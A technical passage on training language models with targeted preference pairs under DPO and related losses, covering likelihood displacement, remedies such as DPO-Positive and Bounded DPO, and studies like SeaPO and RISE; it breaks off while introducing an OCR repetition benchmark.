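$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

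If the desired model would write an answer less often than the reference model would, that answer should appear among the rejected ones more often than the reference model would write it. Rearranging the earlier density-ratio formula gives the same result. The formula also covers chosen answers from another source if their distribution replaces the first $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Suppose the reference model invents a source in 20% of its answers and the developer wants 2%. With $\beta = 1$, invented sources get a weight of $0.2 \times (0.2/0.02) = 2$ and other answers get $0.8 \times (0.8/0.98) = 0.65$, so about 75% of the rejected answers should invent a source. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figure is only 24%, which would be too few in practice because training stops well before the optimum.

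Won and colleagues present the formula as a way out of the dispute over wide and narrow gaps, because it favours neither and only requires the rejected answers to reflect the change the developer wants. If the desired model should write answers of the same length as before, and length has nothing to do with the failure, the ratio is the same for long and short answers, so length should have the same distribution in the rejected answers as in the chosen ones. This is a theoretical argument for targeted pairs, because it implies that rejected answers should differ from chosen ones only in what is supposed to change.

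To use the full formula, a developer would need to know the probability of every answer under a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can state a desired rate for invented sources, but not for everything else. Won and colleagues confirmed in a synthetic test, with a small set of possible outcomes, that DPO recovers the desired distribution from such data. This result supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show that rejected texts made this way would train a better language model.

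### Choosing the answers in practice

Before training, a developer can first check the chosen answers by having a judge compare them with the current model's own answers to the same prompts. If the chosen answers usually lose, improving them is likely to help more than adjusting the rejected ones. Chosen answers made by repairing the model's own answers normally pass this check, because each is the same answer with one fault fewer. Error injection needs more care, because the chosen answer is the correct text the editor started from, which may be worse than the model's own answer.

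An ordinary failure makes a better rejected answer than a spectacular one, so a developer who samples hundreds of answers to find a failure shouldn't automatically use the lowest-scoring one. A practical rule from Xiao and colleagues is to take the rejected answer from a small sample, such as the worst of five, and use the large sample only to find a better chosen answer.

Filters for generic pairs can remove good targeted ones. Liu and colleagues set a minimum score for the best answer, which is sensible for targeted pairs too. But they also require a gap of at least 2 points between the chosen and rejected answers. A general judge might give 9 to a one-sentence answer about boiling eggs and 8 to the same advice in two sentences, and the gap filter would then remove the pair. For targeted pairs like this, a check for the named failure should replace the gap filter. Very similar answers cause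 a separate problem in DPO, which a larger score gap wouldn't necessarily solve.

Having one model write all the chosen answers and another write all the rejected ones is also risky, because style alone may then distinguish them, unless the rejected answers are close edits of the chosen ones. Using several models to write both kinds of answer makes them harder to tell apart by style.

Finally, the developer should decide how far each change should go. The target for invented sources is zero, but a model can become too brief or too cautious, or use too many headings. For qualities like these, the data should also include pairs whose rejected answer has too much of the desired feature, and the developer should measure the feature's rate at several points during training.

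## Training on pairs that are almost identical

As the first section showed, the DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. In that section's example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 3. If they had fallen by 4 and 9 instead, the margin and loss would be the same, but the chosen answer would be less than a fiftieth as probable as it was before training.

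Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the chosen answers become less probable on average even though the loss is falling. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so other answers must become more probable. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good, such as the same advice in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Generic pairs can cause it too, but targeted pairs are especially likely to because their two answers share so much text.

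### One changed number, token by token

Suppose the chosen answer is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" and the rejected answer has "three" instead of "ten". Treating each word as one token, the difference between their log-probabilities is

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{ten} \mid \text{Boil it for})}{\pi(\text{three} \mid \text{Boil it for})} + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{suffix}} \log\frac{\pi(t_i \mid \ldots\text{ten}\ldots)}{\pi(t_i \mid \ldots\text{three}\ldots)}$$

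DPO's upward and downward pushes on the shared opening, "Boil it for", cancel, as in the earlier egg pair. At the edited word, DPO raises the probability of "ten" and lowers that of "three", as intended. Both answers end with "minutes, then cool it in cold water", but this suffix follows "ten" in one and "three" in the other, so its probabilities differ slightly and the two pushes on it don't cancel.

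Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out which way the suffix moves. Their simplified model lets training adjust the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. Making a token more probable pushes the logits along $e - s$, where $s$ lists the current probabilities and $e$ has a 1 for that token and 0 for every other. For a suffix token, DPO adds this push for the chosen answer and subtracts it for the rejected one:

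$$(e - s_w) - (e - s_l) = s_l - s_w$$

The term that would have raised the token's probability has dropped out. What remains lowers that probability if the token is more probable after the correct number than after the wrong one.

For example, if "minutes" has a probability of 0.9 after "ten" and 0.8 after "three", and a single alternative has the remaining probability in each case, one small step lowers the log-probability of "minutes" in the chosen answer by 0.02 units. If the probability of "ten" was 0.6 before the step and that of "three" was 0.3, the same step raises the log-probability of "ten" by $1 - 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7$ units. Thirty-five suffix words like "minutes" would cancel that gain, and a longer suffix would make the whole chosen answer less probable.

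The direction reverses if the suffix fits the wrong number better than the right one. A real network also shares its parameters across all positions, so even the probabilities of the opening words can shift.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of a shared suffix by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gave the right label and the rejected answer gave the opposite one. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", training made the chosen answer more probable. When both answers also ended in "sentiment", training made the chosen answer less probable, and the longer suffix "sentiment based on my judgement" made its probability fall further.

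The same reasoning extends to a full network. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, one small DPO step changes the chosen answer's log-probability by approximately

$$C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ measures how far a step that lowers the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one. Almost identical answers have almost identical gradients, so the two terms nearly cancel and a small difference decides the direction. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, in which case both answers can become less probable.

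### When displacement harms the model

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) linked displacement to small edit distances. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, chosen answers became less probable during DPO when only a few changes would turn the chosen answer into the rejected one.

Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor predictor on UltraFeedback. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity, and chosen answers became more probable in almost every group sorted by edit distance. A measure based on the model's internal state worked much better. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings, the vectors from which the model predicts each next token, over the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

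$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Groups with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers, in exactly the predicted order.

This doesn't refute the finding in *Smaug*, because UltraFeedback's answers come from separate generations, not one-word edits. But it creates a problem for targeted pairs whose answers are almost identical. Those answers have almost equal sums, so the pairs score close to zero, while pairs with clearly different answers can score far below zero. Razin and colleagues recommend using sufficiently distinct answers and discarding pairs with high scores. A developer who applied their strictest filter to a mixed dataset could discard most of the almost identical pairs.

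They also showed that displacement can be severe even with one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" became much more probable. They attribute this to "No" and "Never" having similar vectors in the model's output layer. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those vectors. Taking the difference removes much of their shared negative meaning, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes". The calculation by Yuan and colleagues does not capture this effect for single tokens because it keeps the hidden embedding fixed.

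Displacement also undermined safety training. Razin and colleagues had the model they were training answer each unsafe prompt twice, and marked refusals as better than answers that complied. A reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

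This training was meant only to increase refusals, but refusal rates fell, and they fell by similar amounts on other prompts. Training only on pairs in which both answers were refusals also reduced refusals. Those pairs were generic, but a targeted dataset could easily contain similar ones, such as a polite refusal chosen over a preachy one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals.

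Mathematics is another risky area. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies in which DPO worsened models' mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement matters more there because few answers are correct. If a good explanation of how to boil an egg becomes less probable, many others can take its place, but a solution to an equation has fewer good substitutes.

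The harm may also build up across pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that updating on one pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but also made answers with similar meanings more likely. This spillover could cause displacement when a dataset contains many related pairs. In a targeted dataset, one chosen answer may have several rejected versions, so training lowers the probability of nearly the same text several times.

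Still, a fall in the chosen answer's probability doesn't prove harm. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that this displacement is often harmless. Outside safety training, the evidence of harm is mostly correlational, including Tang's agent runs and the two runs by Geng and colleagues that made Tülu worse.

### Tool calls that differ by a few tokens

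In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem with targeted pairs. They wanted models to call software tools with the right parameters. One checklist named eight general errors, such as a missing parameter, an empty value or a parameter the user didn't ask for. A second gave examples of these errors for each tool. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct use the checklists to put one error into each correct call.

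One prompt asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The rejected answer makes the same two calls as the chosen one, except that it also passes an unneeded "n": 4 to the area tool. When Cui and colleagues trained on such pairs with DPO, the log-probabilities of both the correct and the faulty calls fell.

Cui and colleagues also report that DPO's gradient vanished, which they attribute to the two answers having nearly equal log-probabilities. That explanation is incomplete, because answers with equal log-probabilities can have very different gradients, as these do at the edited token. A shrinking gradient can also mean that the model has already learned to rank the pairs. The fall in the correct calls is stronger evidence of a problem, although Cui and colleagues give no benchmark score for the DPO model.

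They switched to Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which scores each answer separately against a reference point $z_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_w\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\Delta_w - z_0))\big] + \lambda_l\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \Delta_l))\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since training began, $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set the weight of each kind of answer. Cui and colleagues argue that KTO raises the probability of the correct tokens as long as it pushes harder on the chosen answer than on the rejected one. With equal weights, both pushes are the same size at the first step, so this condition isn't met until the rejected answer has moved further from the reference point $z_0$ than the chosen one has.

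KTO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five tests from 64.67 to 73.38, counting a call as right only if both the tool and its parameters were correct. This gain is measured against the model before KTO, so it includes whatever the model learned from seeing correct calls. On one test, four Qwen models averaged 89.2 when trained with errors from both the general and tool-specific checklists, compared with 79.0 when the errors came from the general checklist alone.

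### Changing the balance between the two answers

Most remedies make training push harder on the chosen answer than on the rejected one. If $a_w$ is the weight on raising the chosen answer and $a_l$ the weight on lowering the rejected one, the first-order change in the chosen answer is proportional to

$$a_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - a_l \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

Yuan and colleagues use this form to compare losses. When the two answers are almost identical, the inner product is close to $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, so the chosen answer becomes more probable if $a_w/a_l$ is clearly above 1. The table lists that ratio for $\beta = 0.1$ at the start of training and after changes of −4 and −9.

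| Loss | Ratio at the start | Ratio after −4 and −9 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$ | 21 | 27 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 1 | 6 |
| APO-zero | 1 | 1.2 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.02 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2 | About 8,100 |

**An added likelihood term.** The simplest remedy adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

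The added fine-tuning term raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including the shared ones, but it can outweigh the DPO term. DPO weights the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability by at most $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ the added term's weight is always at least ten times as large. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on a small sample of UltraFeedback. The added term drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference. A small $\alpha$ avoids this but may not stop displacement. In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, the term prevented the drop in refusals but increased them less than filtering the pairs did.

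**DPO-Positive.** *Smaug* introduced a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer falls below its original probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_w)\big)$$

The implicit rewards $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are $\beta\Delta_w$ and $\beta\Delta_l$. With $\lambda = 5$, a pair with $\Delta_w = -4$ and $\Delta_l = -9$ incurs a penalty of 2, which increases the loss from 0.474 to 1.701. A pair with $\Delta_w = +2$ and $\Delta_l = -3$ incurs no penalty. The method therefore changes DPO's loss only during displacement, when the chosen answer is less probable than it was at the start. In a toy test by Cho and colleagues, one chosen answer stayed almost exactly at its starting probability, while answers outside the pair became more probable.

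**Anchored preference optimisation.** D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed two losses for different relations between the data and the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss is the same as KTO's with equal weights and $z_0 = 0$, apart from a constant. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the chosen answers are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when they are worse.

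Choosing the wrong version of APO can make the model worse. On CLAIR pairs, whose chosen answers came from a stronger model, APO-zero gave the 7.65-point gain reported earlier, while the best APO-down checkpoint was 1.05 points worse than the original model. On the off-policy judged pairs, where weaker models had written about 80% of the chosen answers, APO-down improved the model by 2.70 points and APO-zero by 0.80. The rule didn't work for the Stronger Preferred pairs. Their chosen answers were better than Llama's, but APO-zero still made the model worse, and only fine-tuning on the chosen answers helped.

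APO-zero suits a targeted pair with a good chosen answer, but it protects that answer only weakly at first. Its ratio starts at 1, as in DPO, and rises only to 1.2 in the example. APO-down is a poor fit because it would also lower the probability of the correct text that the two answers share. If the chosen answers are worse than the model's own, replacing them makes more sense than using APO-down.

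**Bounded DPO.** DPO can keep reducing its loss by lowering the rejected answer, however improbable that answer already is. Cho and colleagues limit this by replacing the rejected answer's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

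With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the rejected answer's original probability. Changes of −4 and −9 now give a loss of 0.872, which is worse than the starting value of 0.693, while +2 and −3 give 0.570. For a single pair, if the loss never rises above its starting value, then

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

so the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while one pair gets worse, so the guarantee doesn't hold for each of them.

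Bounded DPO also helps from the first step, because its ratio starts at 2. But it soon stops lowering the probability of the rejected answer, which is a drawback if the failure is dangerous and the developer wants it as rare as possible.

Cho and colleagues compared these losses on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and GSM8K. They trained on generic data.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
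|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO scored highest each time, but each score comes from one training run. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so sampling error alone is about two points for the smaller model. These results are modest evidence for Bounded DPO in general and little evidence about its value for one-word edits.

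### Training only on the edited step

A more direct remedy removes the troublesome suffix from the loss. If a program knows where the two answers differ, it can apply DPO to those tokens alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w^{\text{edit}} - \Delta_l^{\text{edit}}]\big)$$

In the egg pair, this leaves only "ten" and "three" to compare. Where each answer is a single agent action, as in Verma's pairs, the data itself has a similar effect because the answer ends with the action.

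Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, use a softer version for computer code. They sampled ten programs per problem and looked for a correct and an incorrect program with long matching openings and endings. The part between was often decisive: continuing from a correct middle part led to a working program up to 90% of the time, against 3% from an incorrect one. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focused}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,w(\Delta_w^{\text{mid}} - \Delta_l^{\text{mid}}) + \Delta_w^{\text{suffix}}\,]\big)$$

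with $w = 2$. It doubles the weight of the part that differs and leaves out the rejected answer's ending. The chosen ending remains, so training raises it instead of setting the two endings against each other.

Zhang and colleagues report a 42.86% relative improvement on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding test, for a Qwen model that had already been extensively trained. A relative gain on very hard problems may amount to only a few extra solutions.

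Both versions need a reliable record of where the edit is, which developers have for injected errors but not for independently written answers. Also, when an error changes the rest of the argument, the edit isn't confined to one short step. The strict version doesn't prevent the kind of displacement Razin and colleagues found with "No" and "Never", where the whole answer was a single edited token.

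### What to log during training

The loss and the margin alone don't show displacement, so the developer should also plot $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ separately, on both training pairs and held-out pairs. For edited answers, splitting each change between the edited tokens and the suffix helps, because the two parts can move in opposite directions. Dividing by the number of tokens also helps, because a fall of 4 spread over 400 tokens is very different from a fall of 4 at a single number in the answer.

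| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Further sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The failure becomes rarer in new samples | Continue |
| Falls | Falls further | Most of the chosen answer's fall is after the edit | Use the focused loss or train only on the edited step |
| Falls | Falls further | The correct edited token also falls | Try Bounded DPO or DPO-Positive, and inspect what replaces that token |
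| Falls | Falls further | The model's own answers beat the chosen ones | Replace the chosen answers, or use APO-down if that is impossible |
| Rises | Rises | The failure is no rarer in new samples | Reduce any likelihood term and give the edited tokens more weight |
| Rises steeply | Falls | New samples copy the training answers | Reduce the likelihood term or stop earlier |
| Hardly moves | Hardly moves | The margin stays near zero | Give the edited tokens more weight or raise the learning rate |

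These remedies follow from how the losses work, but no study described above compared all of them on the same targeted pairs. A small fall in the chosen answer's probability may not need fixing if new samples remain good, because the model may be wording the same answer differently.

Log-probability curves can't show whether the model is learning the intended behavior. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, and the curves for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred looked very similar, although the resulting models performed very differently. It is therefore still necessary to count how often the named failure appears in new samples.

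## Do targeted errors beat generic rejected answers?

A developer who trains on targeted pairs and sees the model improve still doesn't know whether the targeting helped. The chosen answers may have caused most of the improvement, or any faulty rejected answer might have worked as well. To find out, the developer has to train several copies of one model on the same prompts and chosen answers, with the same number of examples, and vary only the rejected answers. The table shows the egg prompt in four such training sets, where the chosen answer is always "Boil it for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water."

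| Training set | Rejected answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers only | None, because this is ordinary fine-tuning | How much the good answers teach by themselves |
| Generic | The lower-ranked answer that opens with "Great question!" | What ordinary preference pairs achieve |
| Unnamed error | "Boil it for about two minutes, then cool it in cold water", from an editor told only to add a mistake | The effect of a close and reliably worse answer |
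| Named error | "Boil it for about ten minutes. Then cool it in cold water", from an editor told to break the one-sentence rule | The effect of choosing which mistake to add |

Only the comparison between named and unnamed errors tests the targeting. The edits in those two sets should be about equal in size and severity, because otherwise a difference in either could be mistaken for an effect of targeting.

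The developer then has to count both the named failure and other failures in new answers, and rare failures need large tests. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2% and 1% at the usual 5% significance threshold, the developer needs about 2,300 answers from each model. Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the data, so the developer has to train on each set several times. None of the experiments in this section meets all these conditions.

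### SeaPO: three kinds of error

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *SeaPO*. They used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. In their generic version, they used one answer as the chosen answer and randomly picked the rejected answer from the other three. For the targeted version, they kept the prompts and chosen answers but created each rejected answer by having the model they were about to train add an error to the chosen one. The error was one of three types: correctness (a wrong fact or calculation), logic (such as a contradiction or an unsupported conclusion) or hallucination (an invented fact).

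The researchers trained four models with KTO, which scores each answer separately, and averaged seven benchmark scores. Two of the seven come from TruthfulQA, so the last column gives the advantage of the edited answers over the original ones without those two scores.

| Model | Before | Original rejected answers | Named errors, three types mixed | Advantage | Advantage without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
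| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 | 2.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Every model scored higher with the edited rejected answers than with the original ones, but Llama's whole gain came from TruthfulQA. On the other five tests, Llama did worse on average with the edited answers, scoring 4.7 points lower on a set of reasoning tasks and about 3 lower on school arithmetic. When trained with DPO instead of KTO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.8 with the original answers and 69.4 with the edited ones, so the advantage isn't specific to KTO.

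Rao and colleagues attribute the advantage to label quality. A rejected answer picked at random from UltraFeedback may be as good as the chosen one, while an answer with an added error is almost certainly worse. That is a good reason to edit answers, but it applies to any type of error. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also tested an editor that added errors of no specified type, which isolates the effect of naming the error.

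| Rejected answers | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, single answer | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | 46.8 | 73.4 | 51.0 | 65.7 |
| Unnamed errors | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 | 69.1 |
| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| Logic and correctness, mixed | 52.9 | 79.8 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Logic and hallucination, mixed | 52.5 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 70.7 |
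| All three, mixed | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 | 70.2 |

Replacing the original rejected answers with ones containing unnamed errors raised the average score by 2.8 points, and using the mix of all three named types raised it by another 1.7. So more than half of the mix's advantage over the original answers came from adding errors of any kind. Rao and colleagues tried eight datasets of named errors, which beat unnamed errors by an average of 1.0 point, though correctness errors did slightly worse than unnamed ones.

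It is hard to say whether that lead is real, because Rao and colleagues used a single random seed and give no error ranges. Assuming the tests were their usual sizes, the choice of questions alone gives each average an error of roughly 0.6 points. Oddly, mixing logic and correctness errors gave only 52.6 on TruthfulQA, while logic errors alone gave 59.5 and correctness errors alone gave 57.8. On GSM8K, the same mix scored at least 8 points higher than either type alone. Mixtures might really behave this way, but we would also expect swings like these if single runs vary by several points, and only repeated runs could settle it.

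The control is fairly strong. Its scores are identical to those of the best run in a separate experiment on severity, where the average was 66.4 when the editor made a few errors, 67.4 with a moderate number, 68.5 with many, and 64.4 with almost nothing but errors. The named errors were therefore compared with the best of four unnamed versions. Severity affected the scores more than the names of the errors did, so a fair test has to match severity.

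### Whether the errors were really there

Rao and colleagues asked two large models whether each rejected answer contained the intended type of error. Depending on the error type and the model, the checkers found it in 38,894 to 47,069 of the edited answers, compared with 6,515 to 12,367 of the original ones. If the check covered all 64,000 prompts, 61% to 74% of the edited answers showed their named error. A substantial minority of the pairs may therefore not have been targeted, which could have hidden some of the benefit of naming errors.

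Nobody checked whether the edits also introduced other faults, and the published examples suggest that they did. One prompt is a request to paraphrase a metaphor by Thoreau and say whether his metaphors still apply to readers today. The editor distorted the paraphrase, as instructed, but also deleted the paragraph on whether the metaphors still apply. A model could learn from that pair to answer the whole prompt, which is unrelated to logic. In the hallucination example, the editor replaced the atoms in an account of early physics with "tiny invisible fairies", which a model is unlikely to write unprompted.

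Truthfulness depended on how capable the model adding the errors was. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on TruthfulQA when a 1.5-billion-parameter model added the errors, and 60.2 when either Qwen2.5-7B itself or a 72-billion-parameter model added them.

TruthfulQA is an imperfect measure of invented facts. The version used here scores the model on which of several ready-made answers it assigns the highest probability. A model with a higher score more often favors true statements over popular misconceptions, but it might still invent a cookbook when someone asks it for a source. To measure that, Rao and colleagues would have had to collect free-form answers and check the claims in them.

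### RISE: slips within a step

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024; not the SaFeR-ToolKit team), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, started from mistakes models actually make. On MATH, about 75% of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's errors were slips within a step that otherwise took a sound approach: miscalculations, wrong substitutions, dropped terms, or the wrong calculation order or symbol. Miscalculations alone made up about 60%.

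The method, RISE, samples five solutions to each problem from the model being trained. It pairs one that reaches the right final answer with one that doesn't. This pair is generic because nobody controls where or how the wrong solution fails. The same model then edits single steps of the correct solution to add one of the five slips, changing only about ten tokens. In an edited pair, the prompt is the problem and the correct steps so far, and the two answers are the correct step and its edited version. The loss therefore doesn't compare the rest of the solution. Training applies DPO to both kinds of pair and adds a small likelihood term whenever a chosen answer becomes less probable than it was at the start of training.

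Training on about 4,500 samples raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score from 85.4 to 88.4 on GSM8K and from 52.2 to 59.9 on MATH. Xu and colleagues report the MATH gain as 7.9 points, but the scores differ by 7.7. Their further experiments show how much of that gain depends on the named errors.

| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |
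| Generic pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both, without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 |
| Both, with unnamed errors | 88.3 | 59.7 |
| Both, with named errors (RISE) | 88.4 | 59.9 |

Edited pairs alone did no better than generic pairs alone. The same was true for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 86.6 and 50.3 with edited pairs and 86.8 and 49.9 with generic ones. Naming the errors also made almost no difference. When Xu and colleagues told the editing model to introduce an error without naming a kind, accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.2 points, which is well within chance. This may be because almost any small edit to a line of arithmetic produces one of the kinds of error they had listed, so the unnamed errors may have been much the same as the named ones.

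Combining the two kinds of pair seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues compared RISE with generic DPO on four models, and on a second set of training problems for one of them. RISE scored higher in all ten comparisons, five on GSM8K and five on MATH, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points, which is unlikely to be luck. But RISE also trained on more pairs. Its dataset was twice the size of the generic one for Qwen2-7B, with one edited pair per problem, and four times the size for Llama, with three. A larger dataset doesn't guarantee a better model here, since adding still more edited pairs lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy. However, the experiment didn't include a run that replaced the edited pair for each problem with a second generic pair.

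Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone, with no rejected answers, produced 6.9 of the 7.7 points gained on MATH, which is perhaps the result that most weakens the case for the whole approach. The rejected answers made more difference on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where fine-tuning cut the model's score from 43.9 to 31.1 and RISE raised it to 47.5. Xu and colleagues don't give the settings for the fine-tuning run, so a gentler one might have done less damage.

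### Whether the named slips became rarer

To count the slips, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in each wrong solution to a MATH problem. They checked 50 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 46.

The RISE model made fewer of the predefined slips than the model trained with generic DPO. The difference was clearest for wrong substitutions and dropped terms, which only RISE reduced. This is better evidence for targeting than the accuracy figures, because the pairs were meant to reduce these slips. However, RISE was compared only with generic pairs, so pairs with unnamed errors might have had the same effect.

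Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. Part of the increase may come from how errors were counted, because GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution. If a solution has a slip in its second step and a misunderstanding in its fourth, only the slip is counted. Once training removes the slip, the misunderstanding is counted instead, even though the model understands the problem no worse than before.

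Concentrating on one type of error didn't help. Datasets dominated by miscalculations, substitutions or omissions gave MATH scores of 59.0, 58.6 and 58.7, all below the 59.9 from a random mix. Rao and colleagues also got their best averages from mixtures. When they put all three types of error into the same rejected answer, the average was 69.1, compared with 70.2 when each rejected answer had one type. This favours using one type of error per answer, but the difference is no larger than the unexplained swings in the same experiment.

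### Larger models gain less

RISE raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH score by only 1.0 point, from 68.8 to 69.8. The gain was small partly because a stronger model has fewer errors left to fix, but RISE also removed a smaller share of those errors, about 3% compared with about 16% for the smaller model. It didn't increase the number of problems solved out of 30 on AIME, a contest with much harder problems. Xu and colleagues think the AIME failures come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from slips.

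An older method, Step-DPO, uses wrong steps that GPT-4 helps locate in the model's own solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.8 on MATH with Step-DPO and 59.9 with RISE. The 72-billion-parameter model scored higher with Step-DPO, at 70.8 versus 69.8 with RISE. Real mistakes may become more valuable as the model improves, because a strong model seldom makes the simple slips that an editor inserts, but one pair of scores is weak evidence for this.

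All the models in these two experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so a 2026 model may make fewer of these mistakes and gain less.

### Text that repeats itself

Repetition loops are easier to count than slips of reasoning. A language model sometimes repeats a word or passage until it reaches its length limit. Each repetition makes the next one more probable, so the model can't easily stop. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models that transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. Loops also cost money, because one stuck request occupies the hardware for as long as several normal ones.

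They built their DPO data from 23,726 pages. Four fine-tuned models transcribed each page, a judge scored their transcriptions and the reference transcription, and the team kept 49,170 of the possible pairs. During filtering, they kept looping transcriptions as rejected answers wherever they could, so the dataset mixes ordinary scored pairs with pairs chosen to show looping.

The benchmark has 496 pages. Cardoso and colleagues report percentages, which the table shows as page counts. They give two different figures for olmOCR after DPO.

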